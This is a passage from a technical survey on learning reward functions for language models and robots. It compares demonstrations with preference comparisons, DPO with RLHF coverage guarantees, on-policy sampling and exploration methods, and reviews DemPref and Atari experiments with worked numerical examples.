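Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss. This accounts for the uncertainty, but it still doesn't produce a belief, because it assigns no probabilities to the candidate reward functions.

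DemPref uses both demonstrations and preferences to update the same belief about the reward. The usual reward-model loss contains no demonstrations, so it doesn't directly train the reward model to score them highly. They affect the reward model only indirectly, through the SFT model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes this separation of the two kinds of data as typical.

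Finally, developers set β by hand, whereas in Bayesian updating the amount of data determines how far the posterior moves from the prior. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. DemPref also has a hand-set number, α, but the exponent in its formula grows with each demonstration, and each new answer multiplies the belief by another factor. In the language-model formula, the weight of a given reward estimate relative to the SFT model depends only on β.

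When β is small, a few comparisons can outweigh many demonstrations. If 80 of 100 demonstrations are of A, the SFT model gives A odds of 4 to 1. If A then wins 1 of 4 comparisons, those odds are multiplied by (1/3)^(1/β). The resulting probability of A is 57% at β = 1, 31% at β = 0.5, and 0.007% at β = 0.1, which is Rafailov and colleagues' default. The formula allows this, but real reward models share their parameters across many prompts and wouldn't fit four comparisons so literally.

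### Adding two rewards or pooling the data

Li and colleagues work out what this means for the choice between sequential and joint training. They consider one prompt, a finite list of responses, and a policy that can give each response any probability. SFT then reproduces the frequencies in the demonstrations. One can write these frequencies as if they came from an implicit reward,

R_D(y) = β log(share of demonstrations showing y) + constant

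Let R_P be the reward fitted to the comparisons. Putting both into the formula for the best policy gives

π_sequential(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) exp(R_P(y)/β) ∝ exp((R_D(y) + R_P(y)) / β)

So sequential training optimizes the sum of two rewards, each estimated from its own dataset. Both rewards get full weight, however little data was used to estimate them.

Joint training fits a single reward function to all the demonstrations and comparisons at once. With only two possible responses, giving a demonstration is the same act as answering a comparison, because in both cases the person picks A or B. At β = 1, the joint estimate pools the counts of A and B from both kinds of data.

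| Demonstrations showing A | Comparisons won by A | Sequential training gives A | Joint training gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 1 of 4 | 0.571 | 0.779 |
| 80 of 100 | 1,000 of 4,000 | 0.571 | 0.263 |
| 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.941 | 0.800 |

In the first row, sequential training multiplies odds of 4 by odds of 1/3 to get 4/3, a probability of 0.571. Joint training gives (80 + 1) / (100 + 4), or about 0.779. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the sequential result does not change, but the joint result moves most of the way to 0.25. In the last row, the two sources agree on odds of 4, but sequential training multiplies them to get 16, which is more extreme than either source.

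No single choice of β would fix this in all three rows. To reproduce the joint result, sequential training would need β ≈ 8.6 in the first row and β ≈ 0.45 in the second, and no finite β works in the third. The right penalty strength would depend on how much data there is and whether the two sources agree, and it would differ from prompt to prompt.

Li and colleagues add an example in which people are evenly split. The 100 demonstrations are also evenly split, but A wins 6 of 10 comparisons by chance. Sequential training gives A a probability of 0.6, reproducing the chance imbalance in full, while joint training gives it 0.509. The same happens when the amounts are reversed and the small set of demonstrations is uneven by chance.

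Addition especially penalizes responses that nobody demonstrated, because their implicit reward is minus infinity. In a simulation with 50 possible responses, Li and colleagues left the last few out of the demonstrations but included them in the comparisons. Sequential training gave those responses zero probability, and joint training avoided the problem. A real SFT model gives every response at least a little probability, so the effect would be milder.

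Joint training resembles DemPref more closely. Both multiply the likelihoods of the demonstrations and the preferences, but joint training keeps only the best-fitting reward function, while DemPref keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. In theory, the amount of each kind of data determines its weight, but Li and colleagues set the weight on demonstrations by hand in their language-model experiments.

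The figure of 0.941 is a mistake if the aim is to reproduce how people choose. When the same people write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons, and do both equally reliably, the comparisons in the third row only repeat what the demonstrations already showed, and sequential training counts that evidence twice. But developers don't usually want a model that gives the worse response as often as people do. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize it but shouldn't assert it half the time. If A really is better, a policy that gives it 94% of the time gets more reward than one that gives it 80% of the time. The result therefore shows that sequential training estimates people's choices poorly, but it doesn't establish whether sequential training makes a worse assistant.

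Joint training has its own weakness, because it weights the two datasets by size and ignores their quality. In the second row, the demonstrations favor A and the comparisons favor B, and the gap is more than 13 standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. Either people follow different standards when they write and when they judge, or one dataset has a systematic fault. Pooling the counts favors the larger dataset, even if it is the faulty one.

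### What unlimited data would reveal

These examples depend on how many data there are. With unlimited data, would demonstrations and comparisons still tell a learner different things?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data that endless sampling would produce. If two reward functions lead to the same data, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them, so they go into the same group. The source's invariance partition is the division of all reward functions into these groups. Smaller groups mean less ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions in a group lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy.

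Their theorems concern robots, games and other tasks with many steps. One recurring ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the system leaves. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a complete trajectory, the bonuses cancel except for the one at the starting state.

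| Source, with unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping; how reward is split among the possible next states; rewards in places nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards in places nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any trajectory fragments | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
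| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least everything in the second row, plus the scale of the reward |
| Demonstrations, person who always acts optimally | Every change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Comparisons with errors reveal more about a person's preferences than comparisons without. A person who never errs always picks the better option, whether it is slightly better or far better. But a person whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model might pick it 60% of the time when it is slightly better and 99% of the time when it is far better, so the error rate reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

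Text generation is simpler than these tasks because, as Sun and van der Schaar note, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so there is no reward to split among possible next states. Potential shaping changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so demonstrations leave one unknown constant per prompt. The theorem on complete trajectories allows comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, which tie those constants together. Language-model annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons also leave one unknown constant per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues' result implies that these constants do not affect the best policy.

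For a single prompt, one can show directly that the two signals coincide. Treat the whole response as one choice, and let the person have a rationality coefficient α_D when writing and α_C when comparing. Then

log(π(A) / π(B)) = α_D · (r(A) − r(B))

log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = α_C · (r(A) − r(B))

Unlimited demonstrations determine the left side of the first equation for every pair of responses, and unlimited comparisons determine the left side of the second. Either source therefore fixes every reward difference exactly if the coefficients are known, and up to scale if they aren't. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, make the related point that comparisons yield a unique reward function once the reward of one response is given.

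Suppose people write response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and are as reliable when comparing responses as when writing them. Then they will prefer A to B in 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%, of comparisons, A to C in 86%, and B to C in 75%. Someone with unlimited demonstrations could therefore predict these rates without collecting any comparisons.

With both demonstrations and comparisons, we can at most learn how reliable people are at judging relative to writing. If they write A over B 80% of the time but prefer it in 94% of comparisons, they are about twice as reliable when judging. The scale of the reward remains unknown. This matters for the penalized objective because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

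Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone exactly when each can separate some reward functions that the other can't. For a single prompt, this never happens with the sources above. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and noisy comparisons both fix all the reward differences between responses, error-free comparisons fix only the order, and optimal demonstrations fix only which response is best. The differences determine the order, and the order determines the best response, so adding a less informative source to a more informative one contributes nothing.

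### Where complementarity can still come from

The roboticists may still be right that demonstrations and comparisons are complementary. But these theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person, so for language models the reason must be limited data, an incorrect model of the person, or both.

Limited data are the most obvious reason. Suppose people write response C three times in a thousand and response D once in a thousand, and a learner needs to know which is better. Only about 4 in 1,000 demonstrations show either one, so it takes around 25,000 demonstrations to get as many choices between them as 100 direct comparisons would give. But pairwise comparisons could never search the astronomical number of possible responses for a plausible one, while a single demonstration supplies one, so the DemPref argument still holds here.

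Demonstrations and comparisons also complement each other because their noise differs. An error-free judge can establish which of two responses is better with one answer, but the judge's answers never show how much better it is. We can estimate that from the variation in many writers' choices, though it takes many demonstrations.

People may also make different errors when writing replies than when judging them. The Boltzmann model of demonstrations assumes that a person chooses from every available option, which Zeng and colleagues call a limitation. Nobody who writes a reply has considered all possible replies, and a judge can recognize a good one that no writer thought of. Judges have faults of their own, and Korbak and colleagues mention that crowd workers may favor particular varieties of a language.

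Habit is another such error. Zeng and colleagues describe a more general model of choice, in which a person starts from a default policy and shifts toward higher rewards. Its formula is the one for π*, with the person's habits in place of the SFT model. Suppose typing is tiresome, so writers by default favor a short reply over a long one by 9 to 1, but the long reply has a reward higher by log 3. Writers then produce the short reply with odds of 3 to 1, while judges, who don't have to type, prefer the long one by 3 to 1.

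More data won't reconcile the writers' odds with the judges'. Sequential training at β = 1 multiplies the odds and produces each reply half the time, as does joint training with equal amounts of data. A learner that accounted for the habit could divide the writers' odds by nine and get 1 to 3, the same as the judges'. Otherwise, it can't separate preference from reluctance to type using demonstrations alone.

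## Theory of sample size: what the fine-tuned model must cover

People usually compare responses from the SFT model or a later version of it. A good response that the model produces half the time will appear in most comparisons, but people may never see one that it produces once in a million times.

The theorems in this section give rough estimates of how much data training needs. Good demonstrations reduce the data needed in later stages, and collecting comparisons in rounds from the updated model can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. But neither does much to help the model learn a good response that it almost never gives.

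### What demonstrations guarantee

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a procedure close to the language-model pipeline. In place of the SFT model, it uses a policy trained to imitate an expert from N demonstrations. This policy generates the pairs that people compare, and the final optimization penalizes divergence from it, with weight β.

Tiapkin and colleagues assume that the expert is near-optimal, so its average reward is close to the best possible. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the divergence of the expert from the clone is then at most of order SAH/N, up to logarithmic factors. No cloning method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

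The expert's own behavior would receive a penalty of β times this divergence in the final optimization. The final policy has the highest penalized reward, so its reward falls short of the expert's by at most that penalty, plus any errors in estimating the reward and finding the policy. Suppose the divergence is 50/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations it is 0.05. Apart from those errors, the final policy's reward is then at most 0.05 below the expert's at β = 1. With 10,000 demonstrations, β could be 10 and the limit would still be 0.05.

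In this theory, β should therefore grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations. A stronger penalty also reduces the number of practice episodes needed for the final optimization, which is of order 1/(βε), where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. Setting β in proportion to Nε gives Poly/(ε²N) episodes, compared with Poly/ε² without demonstrations, where Poly is a polynomial in S, A and H.

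The episodes that demonstrations avoid involve no human feedback. For a language model, an episode is a generated response, so demonstrations reduce computation but not labeling. The procedure also needs a number of comparisons proportional to ζ/ε, and extra demonstrations don't reduce that number. The constant ζ is large when some trajectories are far better than others, because nearly everyone then prefers the same one and it's hard to tell from their answers how much better it is. If rewards can differ by 10, ζ is about 22,000 under the Bradley-Terry model. So the theorem doesn't confirm the robotics prediction that a few demonstrations greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed.

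The theory identifies when comparisons are worth collecting. The guarantee also requires a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε. If the expert's behavior varies and is slightly worse than optimal, imitating that many demonstrations only brings the policy within about √ε of the best reward, while adding comparisons brings it within ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the gap is 0.1 without comparisons and 0.01 with them. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, imitation alone brings the policy within about ε, and the comparisons add nothing. Human writers vary a lot, so the first case probably applies to language models.

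This result depends heavily on the assumption that the expert is near-optimal. In the finite case, Tiapkin and colleagues build the clone by counting how often the expert takes each action and adding one to every count. With 50 possible responses to a prompt, a response that nobody demonstrated has a probability of 1 in 150 after 100 demonstrations, and 1 in 10,050 after 10,000. This is fine if the expert's responses are the best ones, but if the missing response is better, each new demonstration makes it harder to find.

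### Measuring coverage

Suppose people prefer a warm reply to the user who is panicking about her presentation, but the SFT model gives one only once in 400 times. Then only about 1 pair in 200 contains exactly one warm reply, so 10,000 comparisons include about 50 that provide information about this preference.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, use a rule for how many samples it takes to see a good response. If good responses have a total probability of at least p, then drawing (1/p) · ln(1/δ) samples gives at least a 1 − δ chance of seeing one. For the warm reply, where p = 1/400, a 95% chance takes 400 · ln 20, or about 1,200 samples.

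Theorists usually measure coverage with a coefficient,

C = max over y of π*(y) / π_SFT(y)

where π* is the target policy, the best one under the penalty. A low C means good coverage. If the target gives a warm reply half the time, C is 200, counting all warm replies as one response. If a strong penalty holds the target to one warm reply in 100, C is only 4. A small β therefore sets a more ambitious target, which is harder to cover. C can never exceed exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

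C depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how small they are. A 200-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁶⁰, but its ratio is only 2 if the target produces it twice as often as the SFT model does.

### Why offline methods need broader coverage

Basic DPO is an offline method, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons without generating responses during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO therefore depends on much broader coverage than RLHF does.

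Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The SFT model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The rewards of A and B are 3 and 1, so the target at β = 1 gives A 88% of the time, B 12% and C never. But the comparisons involve only A and B, so the DPO loss depends only on their relative odds. A policy that gives A 8.8% of the time, B 1.2% and C 90% has the same loss as the target. Its divergence from the SFT model is infinite, but this doesn't affect the loss because C never appears in the data.

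Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even when DPO also has to get the size of each reward right. If the implied rewards of A and B are each too low by just 0.01, then at β = 0.1, C can still take almost 10% of the probability. Their theorem shows that such policies fit the data, but not that training will find them. Real SFT models also give every response some probability, so the divergence would be large rather than infinite.

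RLHF generates responses from the current policy throughout training and computes the penalty on them, so the penalty would rise immediately if C became common. Song and colleagues prove that the divergence stays below 2R′/β if the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. In their paper, "online" refers to these fresh responses, which a fixed reward model scores without any new human labels.

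DPO therefore needs global coverage, meaning that the SFT model gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. For 200-token replies, C would have to exceed 10⁶⁰, so the guarantee is useless in practice. RLHF only needs the SFT model to cover policies within a limited divergence from it. This requirement is never stricter than global coverage and can be far weaker. However, a policy with a modest divergence can still give some rare response far more often than the SFT model does.

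This suggests a repair that needs no new preference labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the old comparisons and adds a penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled responses. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it reduced the divergence from about 45 to 27.

In DPO, though, training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others, because they share a neural network's parameters. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the SFT model gives each of them a third of the time. Suppose people compare only the first two and prefer the second by a reward difference of 2. The model can only fit this preference by favoring the second feature over the first, which benefits the third response even more. At β = 1, the probabilities become 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. Both compared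 responses have become rarer, including the preferred one, and the response that nobody compared now has most of the probability. This is the right result if the reward really does follow the features, but a serious mistake if it doesn't.

### How each round improves the next

A developer can also collect new labels as the model changes. In on-policy DPO, people compare pairs of responses from the current policy, the developer updates the policy with the DPO loss, and the next pairs come from the updated policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how coverage changes from one update to the next.

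Kim and colleagues' coverage coefficient, C, compares how much the features of responses vary under the SFT model and the target policy. Suppose a feature is 1 for warm replies and 0 for others. If 1 in 400 of the SFT model's replies is warm, the feature's variance is about 0.0025. If half of the target policy's replies are warm, the variance is 0.25, so C = 100. C can't exceed the ratio of the probabilities, which is 200 here.

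A learner limited to pairs from the starting policy provably needs, in the worst case, on the order of C/ε² comparisons to bring the distance between the learned and true parameters down to ε. For on-policy DPO, the part of the number of comparisons that depends on coverage is only of order C · ln(1/ε). With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these come to 10,000 and about 230.

The saving comes from a feedback loop. The squared error after a round is proportional to C/n, where n is the number of comparisons in the round and C describes the policy that generated them. A smaller error means a policy closer to the target, which covers the target better, so the next n comparisons are worth more. Suppose C = e^(2r) when the current error is r, and the batches are large enough that the new squared error is 0.01 · C. Starting from C = 100, the errors are:

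| Batches of comparisons | C during the latest on-policy round | Error, on-policy | Error, all pairs from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The learner that keeps sampling from the SFT model would need about 77 batches to match what on-policy DPO achieves in four.

The comparison of 10,000 with 230 somewhat overstates the advantage of on-policy sampling. The full bound is the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R now limits the size of the parameters. In the table's example R is 2.3, so the second term is larger and gives 530 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 it gives 53,000, against 1,000,000 for the offline learner. On-policy sampling therefore needs about 19 times fewer samples in both cases, which is a large reduction but not an exponential one. People's answers are noisy, and averaging out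 the noise takes on the order of 1/ε² samples whoever chooses the questions, but on-policy sampling avoids multiplying that number by C.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The policies must be linear softmax policies, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features, and the target must be a policy of this kind. Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If they come from a flawed judge, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. Each batch must contain at least on the order of C comparisons. In the first round both learners sample from the SFT model, so on-policy DPO cannot avoid this initial requirement. Kim and colleagues suggest using more of the labels early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

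A developer can choose on-policy sampling and the reference policy separately. In Kim and colleagues' version, the reference stays fixed at the SFT model. If the developer instead resets it to the latest policy each round and optimizes the same reward again, the result after K rounds is the same as dividing β by K, so the original demonstrations gradually stop mattering. With two responses that start out equally likely, rewards of 3 and 1, and β = 3, the better response has a probability of 66% after one round, 88% after three and 99.9% after ten. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists published methods of both kinds, so we can't tell how long a method's SFT prior lasts just from knowing that it samples online.

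### A sampler that needs two rounds

Kim and colleagues also describe a way to remove C from the bound. Half of each batch still comes from the current policy, and the other half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that the developer computes before training.

This distribution is based on G-optimal design, a statistical method for planning experiments. It allocates questions to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty about any response. If the SFT model's replies differ in length but hardly ever in warmth, random pairs provide plenty of evidence about length but almost none about warmth. The design includes warm replies as often as needed, however rarely the SFT model gives them. The developer first finds the best mix of responses for each prompt and then works out how often to use each prompt.

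After the first round, the learner has a rough but reasonable estimate for every response, so the updated policy covers the target well. The second round samples from that policy and makes the estimate precise where the target's responses vary. With d features, each round takes on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons.

However, the developer needs the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for free text. A practical version has to start from a limited list of candidates. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) takes this approach for DPO with a fixed labeling budget. The model first generates the candidates, then a formula selects the pairs for people to label. The paper proves bounds on the resulting error and reports better results than common heuristics, but the method doesn't adjust its selection as labels come in.

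### On-policy sampling as a way to choose questions

Unlike a learner that maximizes information gain, on-policy sampling takes no account of uncertainty. The questions depend only on what the model finds likely.

Suppose the current policy gives response A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. Earlier comparisons have established that A is better than B, but nobody has compared either with C. If the developer samples two responses independently, they are identical 81.5% of the time. Another 9% of the time the pair is A and B, which labelers have already compared. Fewer than 1 pair in 10 includes C. A learner that maximized information gain would ask about C first. Long responses are rarely identical, but comparing two close paraphrases wastes a labeler's time in much the same way.

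Comparing two responses of nearly equal quality provides little information. Suppose the learner knows how far apart two rewards are but not which is higher. If they differ by 2, one comparison provides 0.47 bits. If they differ by 0.1, people pick the better response only 52.5% of the time and one comparison provides 0.0018 bits, so it would take about 260 of these to learn as much as from a single comparison with a difference of 2. The problem gets worse as training goes on, because a policy that concentrates on good responses tends to produce pairs of similar quality.

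Relevance matters as well as uncertainty. A learner could be very unsure which of two incoherent replies is worse, so asking would have a high information gain, but the answer would be useless because the trained model should give neither reply. On-policy sampling mostly avoids such questions by roughly filtering for relevance. Kim and colleagues' result depends on this filter, since an error does damage only on responses that the policy might give. It therefore seems sensible to let the model propose candidates and then use the learner's uncertainty to choose among them.

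The choice of questions can also change which policy training converges to. If people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, every sampling distribution that includes all the responses leads to the same policy in the limit, and only the speed differs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when preferences don't fit the model, DPO still has a single solution for each sampling distribution. But different distributions can have different solutions. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. No reward function fits all three rates. If all three responses are sampled equally often, DPO's solution implies a 76% preference for A over C. If B makes up only 2% of the samples, the implied preference is about 52%. So as an on-policy learner's sampling distribution changes during training, the solution it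 is converging toward changes too.

### What exploration adds

None of this helps if the policy never samples the best response. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference optimization as mainly reshaping what a model already does.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that the problem can be severe even with two possible responses. When β is below about 0.087 and the SFT model rarely gives the better response, on-policy DPO may stay well short of the best policy for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with one comparison per round. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 comparisons. The bound grows quickly as β shrinks because a small β makes the best policy very different from the SFT model.

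Their method, XPO, makes two changes to on-policy DPO. First, it draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the SFT model. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both from the current policy can stall exploration even when the SFT model has good coverage. Second, it adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of the responses sampled from the SFT model. This shifts probability to other responses, most easily to those that the comparisons haven't yet shown to be bad.

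This is a form of optimism, a standard idea in reinforcement learning in which the learner treats an untested option as if it were good. If the option isn't good, trying it produces the evidence. With this bonus, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the policies under consideration, rather than on how well the SFT model covers them. For two responses, sampling each with probability 1/2 would cover both with a coefficient of 2, however rarely the SFT model gives one of them.

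The guarantee assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, and the bonus makes that much harder because the resulting loss surface may have many local minima. There is also little practical evidence that the bonus helps. In a small experiment, XPO scored about two points higher than the same method without the bonus on two chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used in training can change such scores by three or four points.

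Exploration can save labels even without good coverage, but it can't remove the need for good coverage to save computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, any algorithm that uses a modest amount of feedback has to generate about C responses, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller. For example, if one excellent response is hidden among a huge number of poor ones, a learner can search blindly through possible policies until one happens to favor it, or keep sampling from the SFT model until the response turns up, which takes about C samples.

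Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses this difference. It draws many pairs of responses from the SFT model and requests feedback on a pair only if its two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs haven't covered. For example, once it has enough feedback on length, it skips pairs that differ only in length but still requests feedback on the first pairs that differ in warmth. The number of labels therefore stays limited however many pairs the model generates. This is close to what the roboticists had in mind, since the SFT model generates the possible questions and the learner's uncertainty determines which ones are used. The analysis assumes linear softmax policies and numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues say it extends to comparisons.

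Foster and colleagues also prove that changing the training loss, as XPO does, can't achieve the same efficiency in both labels and computation. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by sampling many candidates from the SFT model for each response and using the learned reward to choose one. The final policy does the same, so each response can take on the order of C samples. If better demonstrations made the warm reply ten times as common in the SFT model, the computation needed for the search during training and for each later response would fall by up to a factor of ten.

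## Experiments with robots and games

In simulations of DemPref, one demonstration saved between 10 and 25 comparisons, which fits the prediction that a few demonstrations replace many comparisons. But more demonstrations didn't always help, and on a robot arm, three demonstrations did worse than one. Later experiments replaced DemPref's short list of features with neural networks, and in some of these, demonstrations also saved a lot of comparisons. But they suggest that the reason is different, and that demonstrations help mainly by getting the system to produce behavior worth comparing.

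### DemPref with simulated users

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft, and moving a robot arm to a goal while keeping it low. For each task, they chose reward weights to represent an imaginary person's preferences. An optimizer given these weights produced the demonstrations, and a program answered the comparisons with some random error. The learner received only the demonstrations and answers. The researchers scored it by the cosine similarity between the weights it learned and the true ones, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

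They gave the learner zero, one or three demonstrations, let it choose its questions by volume removal, and ran each version eight times.

| Task | Features | Comparisons alone needed to match one demonstration plus 10 comparisons | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 30 | Better, but only during the first 10 or so comparisons |
| Lander | 4 | 35 | Better |
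| Arm | 3 | 20 | Worse, though still better than none |

The figures of 30 and 35 exceed the stated length of each run, which is 25 comparisons, so they are best read as rough estimates.

Palan and colleagues attribute the arm result to poor demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm. That would fit the prediction that many poor demonstrations mislead, but they didn't measure the demonstrations' quality in this experiment. The sum missing from DemPref's formula could also explain the result. Without it, each extra demonstration concentrates the belief on weights proportional to the demonstrations' features, whatever the person's actual weights are, so enough demonstrations could do harm even if they were perfect.

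Another experiment varied the quality of the demonstration while testing iterated correction, which keeps the demonstration as one of the options in each question. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations and used the best and the worst. With the worst, 10 comparisons using iterated correction taught the learner as much as about 20 without it in the lander task, and more than 25 did, by a wide margin, in the driving task. With the best, 10 comparisons were equivalent to about 15 for the lander and 20 for driving. So a poor demonstration is less of a problem if the person can replace it early. In a separate test, asking the simulated person to rank three paths worked as well as asking her to pick a favorite from five.

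These simulations show that DemPref works when its assumptions hold. The simulated person's reward function uses exactly the three or four features in the learner's model, and her answers have roughly the kind of error built into that model. Real people might care about something the model leaves out.

### People training a real arm

Palan and colleagues also recruited 15 people to train a physical arm with seven joints. The arm had to get close to a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay low. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because the two combinations gave similar results with a simulated user. Participants gave demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard, then watched it perform in a layout not used in training.

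Participants judged that the arm did the task better with DemPref and preferred to use it in future (p = 0.02 for both). The version trained only on demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. With this version, when one test layout placed the obstacle closer than before, for some participants the arm didn't try to reach the goal.

Many people struggled with the keyboard, yet they didn't rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). One reason may be that they had to wait about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for all 15. Careful question selection adds this waiting time, which isn't reflected in the number of comparisons.

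The study is evidence that comparisons help when added to demonstrations. Nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the study can't show whether demonstrations help when added to comparisons. The evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of comparisons needed therefore comes from the simulated users.

### The order of the data and the choice of questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tested whether demonstrations should come first. It used four simulated tasks: driving, controlling a robot arm, tossing an object into a basket, and an abstract control problem. For each task, the researchers drew 100 random reward functions. Each simulated user gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions, and the learner used the demonstration either before choosing the questions or after.

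Using the demonstration first was consistently better than using it late, but the difference was small, especially for the arm. The researchers used only one demonstration because more would have made the difference very small. Leaving the demonstration out did much more harm than using it late, particularly when there were few questions. This supports the prediction that order matters only because it affects which questions are chosen, and suggests that most of a demonstration's value doesn't depend on when the learner sees it. The demonstration was the best path in a large precomputed set, so the test doesn't show whether a misleading demonstration should come first.

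The method for choosing questions made a bigger difference. With 100 simulated users per task, information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks, with or without an "about equal" button. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to information gain's questions, especially the early ones. Both methods searched a fixed list of 500,000 random questions. This may have put volume removal at a disadvantage, because it benefits from a step-by-step search that stops before it reaches a useless question.

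The researchers then tested both methods on people, 15 for driving and tossing and 12 for the physical arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behavior that resulted. Because it comes from actual people, this is the best evidence from robotics that good questions are easy for people to answer. The samples are small, which is still common. *CRED* (2026), which tests another way of choosing comparisons, had 25 participants who answered six questions per task.

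The stopping rule also performed well with simulated users, ending the questioning close to the point where total information minus the penalty for asking questions was highest. So the counterexample to Theorem 3 may not matter much on tasks like these. However, the researchers first used 100 other simulated users to set the penalty so that questioning would stop at about the time learning leveled off. An engineer with real users would have to guess the penalty.

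### Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues used no hand-picked features. Their reward model was a neural network whose only input was the game screen, with the score blanked out. An expert game tester supplied between three and nine demonstrations for each of nine Atari games. During training, the system repeatedly selected pairs of clips from its own recent play, each under two seconds long, to be compared. In most runs, a program picked the better clip according to the true game score.

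The researchers compared four versions:

- imitation of the demonstrations alone;
- comparisons alone;
- demonstrations followed by comparisons;
- demonstrations followed by comparisons, with extra comparisons in which a demonstrated clip automatically beats a clip from the system's early play.

The versions with comparisons used between 1,133 and 6,800 labels, not counting the automatic ones.

Even with neural networks, a few demonstrations can replace many comparisons. Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the system made no progress with comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, it did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, that is about 90 minutes of labeling plus 84 minutes of demonstrations, compared with nine hours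 of labeling. A single demonstrated episode was often enough for a significant improvement, and half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them.

The demonstrations probably help by bringing the policy to situations worth comparing, whereas in DemPref they supply an initial belief about the reward. In the version without automatic comparisons, they trained only the policy and not the reward model, as in the usual language pipeline. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so nothing worthwhile happens in clips of random play, and comparing them gives almost no information. A policy that starts by imitating an expert reaches parts of the game where one clip is better than another.

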